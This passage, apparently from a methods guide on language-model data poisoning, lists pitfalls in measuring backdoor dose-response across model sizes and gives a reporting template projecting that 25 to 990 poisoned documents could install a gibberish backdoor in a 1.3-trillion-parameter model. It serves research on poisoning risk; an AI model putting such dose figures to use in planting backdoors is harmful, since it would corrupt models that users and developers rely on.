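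| Success falls as the dose rises | In single runs by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents beat 50,000 after the last training stage, but not after the two stages before it | Repeat both doses with more seeds; if the fall remains, find its cause before fitting a curve that can only rise |
| The recipe changes between sizes | Hughes and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted a backdoor that worked well in smaller and larger models | Train a small model with the large model's recipe, and don't pool the sizes if its threshold moves |
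| Post-training changes the curve | In the smallest model in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it cut the effect by 60% at the highest dose but 40% at the lowest | Fit the curve to finished models |

### A template for reporting a projection

A report of a projected threshold should include the doses and effects for the tested models, along with the entries below. The example projects the threshold for the gibberish backdoor to a dense model 100 times the size of the largest one tested.

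| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect and stage | Trigger raises perplexity by more than 50; end of pretraining |
| Models tested | Dense, 600 million to 13 billion parameters, about 20 tokens per parameter |
| Doses and runs | 100, 250 and 500 documents; three runs of each set-up |
| Threshold in the largest tested model | Between 100 and 250 documents |
| Scale exponent and its source | −0.3 to +0.3, from pass-or-fail results |
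| Target model | 1.3 trillion parameters, 26 trillion tokens |
| Projected threshold | 25 to 990 documents, assuming a power law |
| Safety factors included | None |
| Differences not tested | Post-training, mixture-of-experts design, other behaviours, better-designed poison |
| Result that would overturn it | Reliable installation with fewer than 100 documents at 13 billion parameters, or a threshold outside the projected range in a larger model |
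| Held-out test | None |
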